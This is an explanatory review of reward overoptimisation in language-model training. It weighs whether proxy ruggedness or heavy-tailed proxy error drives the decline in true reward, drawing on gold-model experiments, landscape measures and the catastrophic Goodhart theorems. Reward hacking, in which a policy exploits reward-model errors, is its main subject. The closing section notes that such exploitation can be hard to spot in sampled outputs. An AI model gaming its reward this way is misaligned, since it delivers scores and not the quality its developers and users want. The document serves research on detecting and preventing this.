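# Does ruggedness or the tail behaviour of proxy error drive reward overoptimisation?

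## What is reward overoptimisation, and which two explanations compete?

Reward overoptimisation occurs when, past some point, further optimisation against an imperfect measure raises the score but lowers the quality that the score stands for. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Researchers study it mostly in language models, because developers routinely adjust these models after their initial training to score well on a learned or hand-written reward.

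Experiments have repeatedly shown the decline, but its cause is still disputed. One explanation is the local shape of the reward function. If it has many sharp, irregular peaks, an optimiser can find outputs that score highly without being good. The other explanation is the relation between score and quality among the very highest-scoring outputs, regardless of how smooth or rugged the function is around them.

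### Proxy reward, true reward and error

A school exam illustrates reward overoptimisation. The mark is the proxy reward, U, and the student's knowledge of the subject, measured on the same scale, is the true reward, V. The error, X = U − V, includes the effects of lucky questions and a lenient examiner. In an ordinary year, students who know more tend to get higher marks. But a class that drills past papers for months may reach a point where more drilling raises its marks while it learns less of the subject. Drilling beyond that point is overoptimisation.

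With language models, the proxy is often a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit the reward model r to these choices, assuming that an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The error X is therefore meaningful only once U and V are on a common scale.

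*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a language model answered the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" many times, and a small reward model picked the best response. A much larger reward model supplied the true reward. The winner out of ten responses was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. The winner out of a hundred was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a true reward of −0.34. Taken at face value, these rewards mean that the error (proxy minus true) rose from −0.25 to 1.23. The winner out of 30,000, an answer about potholes, had high proxy and true rewards, so the true reward on a single prompt can rise and fall as the number of responses grows. The decline is consistent only in averages over many prompts.

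### Two ways to optimise

A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The base policy $\pi_0$ is the model before optimisation. Two methods of moving away from $\pi_0$ recur in the literature.

Best-of-N leaves the model's weights alone. It draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Policy-gradient training changes the weights. The developer samples responses, scores them, and shifts the weights so that responses with above-average scores become more probable. In the simplest version the update follows

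$$\mathbb{E}\big[(U(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

where y is a response drawn from the current policy π and b is a baseline, often the mean score of several responses to the same prompt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in many of the experiments, adds a limit on the size of each step.

Researchers usually measure how far either method has moved the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$, in nats, over responses from the optimised policy. For best-of-N the standard formula is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which gives about 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and about 10 at N = 60,000, so sixty times as much sampling adds only about four nats.

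A developer who fears that training will carry the policy too far can charge for this distance. With such a KL penalty the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where β sets the price. The exact optimum has a simple form: each response keeps its base probability, multiplied by $e^{U(y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A low price concentrates the policy on the highest scores. As Liu and colleagues explain, the purpose of the penalty is to stop the policy from drifting to places where it exploits weaknesses of the reward model.

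### The gold-model experiment

Measuring how true reward changes with optimisation takes many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The team held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score as optimisation proceeded.

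The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to zero at the base policy, these curves fitted the averages well:

$$V_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad V_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients α and β take different values for the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty. In both formulas, α sets the early rise and β the later decline. It follows from the formulas that the gain from best-of-N peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The gain from reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so it declines more gradually.

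The best-of-N curve is more trustworthy than the reinforcement-learning curve. The team chose the best-of-N form from data up to N = 1,000 before running the experiment out to N = 60,000, where the prediction held. They chose the reinforcement-learning form after trying several, and it cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies gave higher peaks in gold score and slower declines afterwards. So did more comparison data, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement and the same decline. Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more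 alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, and concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different optimisers.

They found that the KL penalty made training settle closer to the base policy but left the gold score at any given distance unchanged, so it worked like stopping early. They warned that this finding could depend heavily on training settings.

These results are now four years old and come from GPT-3-era models, with one neural network used in place of human judgement for others of the same architecture. Later studies have nevertheless found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the same gold-model design and reported that combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same inverted U in methods that train a policy directly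 on preference data, without a separate reward model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most recent follow-up. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and ran best-of-N up to N = 8,192. The height of the peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons. This is very slow growth, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only about 40% over their whole range, a five-hundredfold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form remains a little uncertain. Growth in proportion to M or to its square root fits much worse.

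They also prove a ceiling. In a model where true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL budget K can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The first term reproduces the early rise with the square root of the KL divergence. The second means that beyond a certain budget the data have nothing more to give. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the comparison data. Against such a proxy the true reward levels off and never turns down, however large the budget. So limited data alone explain a plateau. The fall must come from some way in which trained reward models depart from that ideal estimate, and here the two explanations part.

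### Two claims about the decline

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give the first explanation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where they write that reward hacking (their term for a policy exploiting inaccuracies in its reward) "often corresponds to sharp optima" of the proxy. The reasoning is that true quality should change little between two nearly identical responses, so if the proxy scores them very differently, at least one score must be wrong. An optimiser seeking high scores will tend to end up on the response that the proxy overrates.

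Stated generally, the first explanation is that irregular local structure in the proxy both predicts and causes the decline. Irregularity can mean several things, such as the number of local peaks or the drop in reward within a small radius of a point. On any of these readings, the claim would be false if rugged proxies led to no earlier or deeper decline than smooth ones with the same relation between U and V at high scores, or if smoothing a proxy without changing that relation left the decline unchanged.

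Under the second explanation, overoptimisation depends on how much true reward the highest-scoring outputs carry. This can be measured by sampling many responses from the base policy, ranking them by proxy reward, and averaging the true reward of the top tenth, hundredth and thousandth. Harder optimisation should increase true reward if that average keeps rising and reduce it if the average turns down, whether the proxy is smooth or rugged. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) argues for a version in which the outcome depends on the tail of the proxy error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. The general explanation is broader, since proxy reward and true reward can diverge among the highest-scoring outputs for other reasons. It would be false if two proxies had the same relation to true reward among those outputs, but true reward still declined sooner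 under the more rugged one.

Both sides acknowledge gaps in their case. Ackermann and colleagues say they have not shown that their remedy, a penalty on steep gradients, keeps a policy out of regions where the proxy is flat and wrong. For example, Gao and colleagues describe a reward model that has learned from ordinary responses that longer answers are better. Its score can rise smoothly with length, well past the point where readers have had enough. Kwa and colleagues admit that several of their theorems require the error to be independent of the true reward, which "seems to be violated in practice", and the reward models they examined showed no clear sign of the extreme tails that would cause overoptimisation.

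The gold-model experiment cannot show which explanation is right. With a larger proxy, the gold score starts to fall later in optimisation, but a larger network trained on the same data may be both smoother and more accurate on the highest-scoring outputs. Gao and colleagues did not measure these two properties separately.

### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

An older classification helps clarify the second explanation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the link between a measure and a goal. Two, the causal and the adversarial, involve someone intervening in the system or gaming the measure. The other two require only selection on the score.

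Regressional Goodhart is what happens when someone selects on a noisy proxy and thereby also selects for the noise. In the simplest model the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed error. Gao and colleagues work out what to expect when V is normal too:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\mathbb{E}[V]+\big(u-\mathbb{E}[V]-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

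If V and X have equal variances, each extra point of score brings half a point of true reward. The top-scoring candidates are worse than their scores suggest, but a higher score still predicts a higher true reward.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy relates to the true reward differently at extreme scores than at ordinary ones. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A simple rule learned from ordinary cases may leave out terms that are negligible there but large further out, as when someone fits a straight line to a gentle curve. Or the relation itself may change beyond some boundary. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, which changes the link between measured speed and storm damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal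 kind as harder to anticipate.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the early rise (described by α) to regressional Goodhart, and most of the later fall (described by β) to extremal Goodhart. This is their interpretation of the fitted coefficients, which they did not test separately. They have firmer grounds for ruling out independent normal error as the full explanation, because with such error the true reward would have kept rising with the proxy, whereas it eventually fell.

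The distinction matters to the dispute because ordinary regressional error can only slow the rise of the true reward. For the true reward to fall, either the error must have an unusually thick tail, a case that *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses, or the relation between proxy and true reward must change at high proxy values. Both conditions are properties of the joint distribution of U and V, which doesn't describe which outputs are similar to each other. Anyone who blames ruggedness therefore has to show that local irregularity has an effect that the joint distribution doesn't capture.

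### Training without the penalty

For some years developers could leave open which explanation was right, because the KL penalty kept the policy near the base model whatever the cause of overoptimisation. Some recent training runs have dropped the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo did so for tasks with rule-based rewards, where a program checks the answer. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped it because computing the penalty requires keeping a copy of the base policy in memory beside the model in training, and the two did not fit on the team's two H100 processors. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for assisting peer review, keeps the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.1, specifically to prevent overoptimisation.

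A rule-based check leaves less room for error than a learned reward model does, but it can still reward the wrong thing, such as a correctly formatted answer with poor reasoning. Ackermann and colleagues warn that omitting the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language model acting as judge. A team that omits it anyway needs some other warning that the true reward is about to fall. It should monitor how steep the reward has become around the current policy if the first explanation is right, or concentrate its human judgements on the highest-scoring outputs if the second is.

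## What do measures of ruggedness and sharpness capture?

A team that wants to monitor how steep its reward has become first has to choose a measure, and the same reward can look steep by one common measure and flat by another. Measures of ruggedness, an idea from evolutionary biology and combinatorial search, describe how a score varies across a whole set of candidates. Measures of sharpness, an idea from neural-network training, describe how fast performance worsens around one point. Both kinds depend on which candidates or points count as nearby.

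### Neighbours and peaks

In *Rethinking Performance Analysis for Configurable Software Systems*, Huang, Mao and Li (2024) define a landscape by a set of candidates, a score for each candidate, and a rule for which candidates are neighbours. Their candidates are software settings, but the definition applies equally to responses scored by a proxy reward U. They point out that one cannot tell from the distribution of scores alone whether a landscape is smooth or rugged.

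If we shuffled the rewards among the responses, keeping each U with its V, the joint distribution of U and V would stay the same, but the ruggedness could change completely.

The simplest measure of ruggedness counts local optima, meaning candidates that no neighbour beats. Chen, Liang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Useful Surrogate Models for Configuration Tuning Beyond Accuracy*, use the proportion of local optima, which for a score to be maximised is

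$$\mathrm{PLO}=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\mathbf 1\big[U(y)\ge U(y')\ \text{for all}\ y'\in N(y)\big],$$

where Y is the set of candidates and N(y) the neighbours of y. The count ignores height, so a bump of 0.001 weighs as much as the tallest peak. It also behaves oddly on plateaus. Under this formula every response in the middle of a flat region is a local optimum. Huang and colleagues require an optimum to be strictly better than its neighbours, and under their definition none of those responses qualifies.

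### Autocorrelation along a random walk

Counting every peak is impossible when there are too many candidates to list. Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference*, samples the landscape instead. He starts at a random candidate, moves to a random neighbour, then to a random neighbour of that one, and records the scores $U_1,\dots,U_n$. The autocorrelation at lag s is

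$$\rho(s)=\frac{\sum_t (U_t-\bar U)(U_{t+s}-\bar U)}{\sum_t (U_t-\bar U)^2}.$$

$\rho(s)$ is close to 1 when s steps barely change the score and close to 0 when the new score is unrelated to the old one. For a wide class of landscapes, it decays roughly as $e^{-s/\tau}$, where $\tau=-1/\ln\rho(1)$ is the correlation length. Points much more than τ steps apart have effectively unrelated scores.

Weinberger tried this on the N-k model, an artificial landscape over strings of N bits. Each bit contributes a random amount that depends on its own value and on k other bits, and the score is the average contribution. Flipping one bit changes about k + 1 of the N contributions, so ρ(1) should be about 1 − (k+1)/N. In walks of 2,048 steps with N = 96, the measured correlation length was 25 steps for k = 2, 11 for k = 8 and 1.4 for k = 48. The formula agrees well with the last two but predicts 31 for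 k = 2. The landscape has a single peak at k = 0 and very many at k = N − 1, where neighbours have independent scores.

The measure depends on which moves the walk can make. Weinberger notes that bit strings could also change by swapping two bits, which would change each string's neighbours and therefore the autocorrelation. He also assumes that the walk has the same statistics wherever it starts. This assumption probably fails for text, because a walk that starts at a fluent response and replaces words at random would soon reach gibberish and stay there.

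*Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning*, a 2026 study of software tuning, treats an autocorrelation of 0.5 or more as fairly smooth and 0.2 or less as highly rugged. These cut-offs mean little without the step size, and they capture little about plateaus, where most steps leave the score unchanged. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) therefore adds measures of neutrality, which describe how far a walk can go without changing the score.

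### Sharpness and gradient norm

For a reward on continuous outputs, sharpness at y is the worst drop within a radius r:

$$S_r(y)=U(y)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|\le r}U(y+\epsilon).$$

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026), which attributes reward hacking in image generators to sharp rewards, averages this drop over images. Finding the true worst point would require a separate search, so Kim and Sim take one step of length r down the gradient and record the drop there.

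For a small radius, that drop is about $r\,\|\nabla U(y)\|$, so sharpness adds little information beyond the gradient norm, the length of the vector of slopes. At a peak, however, the gradient is zero no matter how narrow the peak is, and the drop depends on curvature. The gradient norm is also zero on a wide plateau, so it cannot by itself distinguish a plateau from a narrow peak. Doubling every score doubles both sharpness and the gradient norm, but leaves the ranking of outputs, the autocorrelation and the number of peaks unchanged.

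### A worked example

Let the true reward be V(x) = x for x between 0 and 1, and let the proxy add a fast ripple:

$$U(x)=x+0.05\sin(200x).$$

The error X is just the ripple. The slope of U is 1 + 10 cos(200x), which changes sign wherever cos(200x) = −0.1. The cosine completes nearly 32 cycles over the interval, so U has 32 peaks inside it and one more at the right-hand end, where U is still rising. V has one peak, at x = 1.

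To estimate the autocorrelation, take x uniformly at random and move a distance h. The autocorrelation is one minus the mean squared change in U divided by twice the variance of U. That variance is about 1/12 + 0.05²/2 = 0.0846, so, ignoring the ends of the interval,

$$\rho_U(h)\approx 1-\frac{h^2+0.0025\,(1-\cos 200h)}{0.169}.$$

| Step h | Proxy U | True reward V | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9997 | 1.0000 | 0.980 |
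| 0.0157 (half a wave) | 0.969 | 0.9985 | −1.000 |
| 0.0314 (a full wave) | 0.994 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

By the cut-offs above, U is smooth at all these steps, even though it has 33 peaks and the error reverses completely over half a wave. The autocorrelation of U barely reflects this reversal because the ripple makes up only about 1.5% of the variance of U. Most of the rest comes from the long upward slope, which also violates Weinberger's assumption that the starting point makes no difference. Within a window a tenth as wide, the slope contributes far less, and the autocorrelation of U at the half-wave step falls to about −0.3, which counts as highly rugged.

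Sharpness depends on the radius in the same way. U has its highest peak at x ≈ 0.982. The largest drop within 0.001 of that peak is 0.001, the same as for V. Within 0.01, the largest drop is 0.076, more than seven times the drop in V.

This proxy has many peaks but does little harm. An optimiser that searches the whole interval ends at x ≈ 0.982 and loses 0.018 of true reward relative to the optimum. One that only climbs from x = 0.5 stops at 0.511. At worst, a climber that starts just left of a trough moves left and loses about 0.015. A much taller ripple of the same wavelength would barely change the result of the full search, because moving one wavelength to the right always leaves the error unchanged and adds 0.031 to V, so the highest peak must lie within 0.031 of the right-hand end. A proxy can therefore be arbitrarily steep and jagged and still lead a thorough optimiser to a nearly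 optimal output.

### Parameters, images and text

The same reward can look rugged in one space and smooth in another. Policy-gradient training moves the weights θ of the policy, and its objective is an average over responses,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,U(y).$$

A small change in the weights shifts a little probability from some responses to others, so J changes gradually even if U jumps from 0 to 1 between two responses that differ by one word. Measuring the ruggedness of J therefore doesn't show how rugged U is.

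*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) uses plots from simulated walking and running to compare searching over the joint torques at every moment with searching over the weights of a network that outputs the torques. The optima were almost round in weight space, while the landscape in torque space had more separate peaks and grew more irregular as the movement got longer.

Because images are continuous, a radius can directly limit how far their pixels may change. Kim and Sim use such a radius to measure sharpness, and their remedy for reward hacking perturbs the generator's weights as well.

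Text has no halfway point between two words, so someone has to choose a distance that defines which texts are "nearby". If the distance is the number of edited words, "The answer is 17" and "The answer is 18" are close, while a faithful paraphrase is far from the original. Comparing embeddings, the vectors a language model assigns to texts, usually puts the paraphrase close to the original but may not separate the two answers.

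*SAGE* (2026) presents a method for improving prompts automatically. For each of three tasks, its developers collected between 58 and 96 prompts, along with their accuracies. They grouped pairs of prompts by the cosine distance d between their embeddings and fitted an autocorrelation of the form $e^{-d/a}$, where a is the range over which accuracies stay related. This form is never negative, so it would miss a reversal like the one in the ripple. The sample was also far from a random walk, since it contained only prompts that had reached the top pool during the search.

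Similarity is also hard to measure between programs. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) reports rugged landscapes with many peaks across six design tasks and six language models, and leaves how to measure similarity between algorithms to future research.

### Why rescaling weights changes sharpness

A further problem with parameter space is that different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a network with one weight in each of two layers computes $w_2\max(w_1x,0)$. With an input of x = 1 and both weights at 1, the output is 1, and no change to the weights within a radius of 0.1 lowers it by more than about 0.14. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, but a change of 0.1 can now set the second weight to zero, which lowers the output at x = 1 by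 1.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, prove that in networks of rectified linear units, the curvature at a minimum of the loss can be made as large as one likes without changing the function the network computes. Multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive factor α and dividing those of the next by α changes the gradient and curvature but not the function. They also observe that KL divergence does not depend on how the weights represent the function. Measuring how far the reward can fall within a given KL divergence of the current policy would therefore avoid this dependence on the weights' scaling.

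Even without rescaling, sharpness is hard to compare between networks. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives the product of L weights as an example. When every weight is 1, the output is 1 for any L, but the sharpness, here the largest curvature, is L − 1.

The usual fix is adaptive sharpness, which scales the permitted change to the size of each weight. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) examined such measures, mainly in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Sharpness did not correlate well with performance on new data. It correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases sharper models did better on data unlike their training data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp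 Minima* (2025) likewise found that models trained with regularisation were sharper and more reliable than those trained without it. These results concern the loss of a trained network, so they don't settle anything about rewards, but they do make it unsafe to assume that a sharp region is a faulty one.

### Reward surfaces in parameter space

The older studies of reward surfaces were meant to explain why reinforcement learning is hard to train. They used games and simulated robots, where researchers treated the programmed reward as the goal itself, so there was no separate true reward that could decline.

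Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, plotted the surfaces of 27 such environments around policies trained with PPO. Along random directions, easy environments tended to have broad peaks, while several games with rare rewards had flat or noisy surfaces. Along the policy gradient, the direction training would take, they found cliffs, where the return holds steady or rises briefly and then collapses. In their main test, they counted a drop as a cliff only if it cut the return by at least half within a normalised distance of 0.04 and covered at least a quarter of the range seen in that environment.

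Sullivan and colleagues then ran a few training steps from 12 checkpoints beside cliffs and 12 others, under eight combinations of settings. A2C, an older algorithm without PPO's limit on step size, lost reward beside cliffs under all eight, with average losses between 0.3% and 8.5%. Away from cliffs, it gained reward under seven of the eight. PPO's average change never exceeded 0.4% in either direction. So cliffs can damage training, but an algorithm that limits its step size largely avoids the damage. They caution that many of these settings were deliberately poor, and that any slope can look like a cliff if the axis is compressed enough.

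Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, show that some surfaces are rough at every scale. They consider control tasks that run forever, with a discount factor γ that shrinks the weight of later costs. If the system is chaotic, two nearly identical policies produce paths that separate as $e^{\lambda t}$, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. When λ exceeds −ln γ, the separation outpaces the discounting. The theory then guarantees only that a change of size δ in the weights alters the objective by at most a multiple of $\delta^{\alpha}$, with

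$$\alpha=\frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}<1.$$

When the exponent is below 1, the objective can be so jagged that it has no gradient, and Wang and colleagues construct examples that reach the bound.

They estimate α by sampling weights at several distances from a point and plotting the variance of the objective against distance on logarithmic axes. A slope near 2 indicates a smooth objective, and an inverted pendulum gave a slope of 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated α at about 0.43.

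This result should not carry over directly to language models. Wang and colleagues note that the objective is smooth when the number of states is finite, as it is for a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum response length. Such a model's objective can be very steep but not fractal. In addition, the roughness in their examples comes from the dynamics of the system, since the cost functions are simple and continuous.

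*Magistral*, a 2025 report on a reasoning model from Mistral AI, directly measures a language model's reward surface. The model's developers found the two directions in which the weights varied most during reinforcement learning, moved the final checkpoint along them, and scored 16 responses to each of 512 prompts at every point. Reward rose along a direction in which responses also grew longer, until they reached the length limit and incurred a penalty. The results are weak evidence about ruggedness elsewhere, since they cover only two of billions of directions, both chosen because training had followed them.

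Other recent work measures the sharpness of the training loss. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a sharpness estimate that needs fewer than ten forward passes, and reports that sharpness increases during training at 7 billion parameters. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), however, finds that models move from sharper regions to flatter ones in the first phase of pre-training. Sharpness can therefore be measured at scale with little compute, but the training loss reflects how well a model predicts text, not how a reward model scores it.

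*The Policy Cliff* (2025) analyses a different phenomenon with a similar name, which is how the best policy changes when the reward function changes. If two responses have almost equal scores, a tiny change to the reward can reverse their order and so replace the best policy altogether, even if the reward is smooth.

### Rugged proxy, rugged truth or rugged error

The proxy U is the sum of the true reward V and the error X, so its ruggedness can come from either or both. Only the error represents misspecification. Researchers usually measure U because they can query it as often as they like, while each value of V may need a human judgement.

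On tasks with exact answers, rewards can differ sharply between near-identical responses without any error. If a problem's answer is 17, the true reward is 1 for a response ending in 17 and 0 for an otherwise identical one ending in 18, and a perfect checker gives the same scores. Ackermann and colleagues' argument that very different scores for near-identical responses must include a mistake therefore fails on these tasks. Away from the correct answer, the checker's reward is flat, so a random walk would mostly yield zeros.

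Smoothing the proxy can even make its error more rugged. If a learned reward model gives both responses 0.5, the proxy is flat between them, but the error jumps from −0.5 to 0.5. A sudden jump in U is much better evidence of a mistake on tasks where quality changes gradually, such as the tone of a letter. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure V on the same pairs of neighbours.

### Judging a proxy by its landscape

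Chen and colleagues compared the landscape of a proxy with that of the real quantity in software tuning. Running a database or a compiler under every possible configuration takes too long, so engineers fit a surrogate model that predicts performance and use its predictions to search for a good one. The surrogate corresponds to U and measured performance to V. The same group had earlier found that more accurate surrogates did not reliably lead to better configurations.

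Under their alternative criterion, a useful surrogate should resemble the real system in its global structure but have less severe local optima. One measure of global structure is fitness-distance correlation, the correlation between a candidate's score and its distance from the best candidate. When the score is to be maximised, a value of −1 means that it improves steadily on the way to the optimum. The rippled proxy above has a value of about −0.99, so by this measure its 33 peaks barely weaken the overall trend towards the optimum.

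Across 18 systems, 10 kinds of surrogate and 16 search algorithms, the criterion correctly identified the more useful of two surrogates in 78% of cases. In one example, a smooth surrogate that looked quite unlike the real landscape gave much better results than a jagged one that closely resembled it, because the smooth surrogate's best region was in roughly the right place and it had fewer points where a search could get stuck.

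This is good evidence that local irregularity in a proxy can reduce true performance. But here the search stops too early at a mediocre configuration, whereas in overoptimisation it continues and the true reward falls. The 78% also can't be credited to ruggedness alone, because the criterion includes global structure. Two of the four global features, skewness and kurtosis, describe only the distribution of scores, including how heavy its tails are, and would stay the same if someone shuffled the scores among the configurations.

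## Can error that is independent of the true reward make optimisation fail?

Independent error can make optimisation fail if large errors are common enough. Theorists often start by assuming that the proxy's error X is independent of the true reward V, which means that the quality of a response doesn't help predict how badly the proxy misjudges it. Real reward models probably violate this assumption, but it is a useful starting point because the outcome then depends almost entirely on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The theorems don't consider which responses are neighbours, so they predict the same outcome for a rugged error and a smooth one with the same distribution.

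### Normal error

Let V and X be independent and normal, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$. A response with score u and true reward v must have error u − v, so among responses with score u the density of v is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_V^2}-\frac{(u-v)^2}{2\sigma_X^2}\Big).$$

The exponent is quadratic in v, so V is again normal among these responses, and its mean is where the exponent peaks. Setting the derivative to zero gives $v/\sigma_V^2=(u-v)/\sigma_X^2$, and hence

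$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=u\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}.$$

This is the regressional formula of Gao and colleagues with both means at zero. If both variances are 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has an average score of 4.6 and an average true reward of 2.3. With 100,000 responses, these averages rise to 6.2 and 3.1, so more selection still increases the true reward.

Whatever its distribution, independent error can't push the average true reward below the base policy's when responses are selected by a threshold on the proxy score. A better response needs less error in its favour to reach the threshold, so it is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. The same reasoning covers best-of-N and the exact optimum under a KL penalty. With these methods, independent error can still waste optimisation and undo earlier gains.

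### How a heavy tail defeats the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues call an error heavy-tailed if its tail decays more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{ax}P(X>x)$ grows without limit for every a > 0. They prove (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, any target M and any ε > 0, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

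The proof assumes that Q has mean zero and moves a little probability into its far tail. For a constant c and a threshold t > c, let q be the probability that Q exceeds t. The proof raises this probability from q to c/t and scales down the probability below t so that the total remains 1, leaving relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged.

This moves probability mass c/t − q from below t, where the average is negative, to above t, where the average exceeds t. The mean therefore rises by more than c − tq. Because Q has a finite mean, tq goes to zero as t grows, so for large t the mean rises by at least about c.

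The cost is easy to calculate because the ratio of new to old probability is constant within each part:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac ct\log\frac{c/t}{q}+\Big(1-\frac ct\Big)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-q}.$$

The second term vanishes as t grows. The first is at most (c/t) log(1/q). With a heavy tail, q eventually exceeds $e^{-at}$ for any a > 0, so log(1/q) is less than at and the first term is less than ac. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the sum of the two terms goes to zero. Choosing c larger than M completes the proof.

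The table shows what happens with c = 10 for an error with tail $P(X>t)=t^{-3}$ and for one with an exponential tail.

| Tail of the error | Threshold t | Rise in the mean | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ | 10,000 | 15 | 0.02 |
| $t^{-3}$ | 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ | 100 | 10 | 9.7 |
| $e^{-t}$ | 10,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

(The rise is 15 in the first two rows because an error with this tail averages 1.5t once it exceeds t.) With the exponential tail, increasing t does not reduce the number of nats needed. With standard normal error, the same move would take about 5t nats, which increases with t.

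Theorem 2 generalises the contrast. Under a light-tailed distribution, a limited KL divergence permits only a limited rise in the mean, and the rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For the exponential error, raising the mean by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats, and stretching the whole distribution achieves this minimum.

Theorem 2 also limits how much the true reward can change. If V is normal under the base policy, a policy K nats away can shift the mean of V by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, which is 0.2 in the first row of the table and 0.024 in the second. The proxy gains 15 points in both rows, so hardly any of that gain can be true reward.

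Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, which build a response one token at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues raise the probability of every response scoring above t by a common factor, then work out the token-by-token probabilities that produce this distribution. So if U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any reward target and any KL limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit. If V is light-tailed, its average under such policies approaches a value no higher than its average under the base policy. This outcome is called catastrophic Goodhart, and none of the results so far requires X and V to be independent.

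A policy of this kind would be hard to catch by reading its outputs. In the second row of the table, only 1 in 100,000 responses comes from the extreme tail, so someone who read 10,000 responses would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of these.

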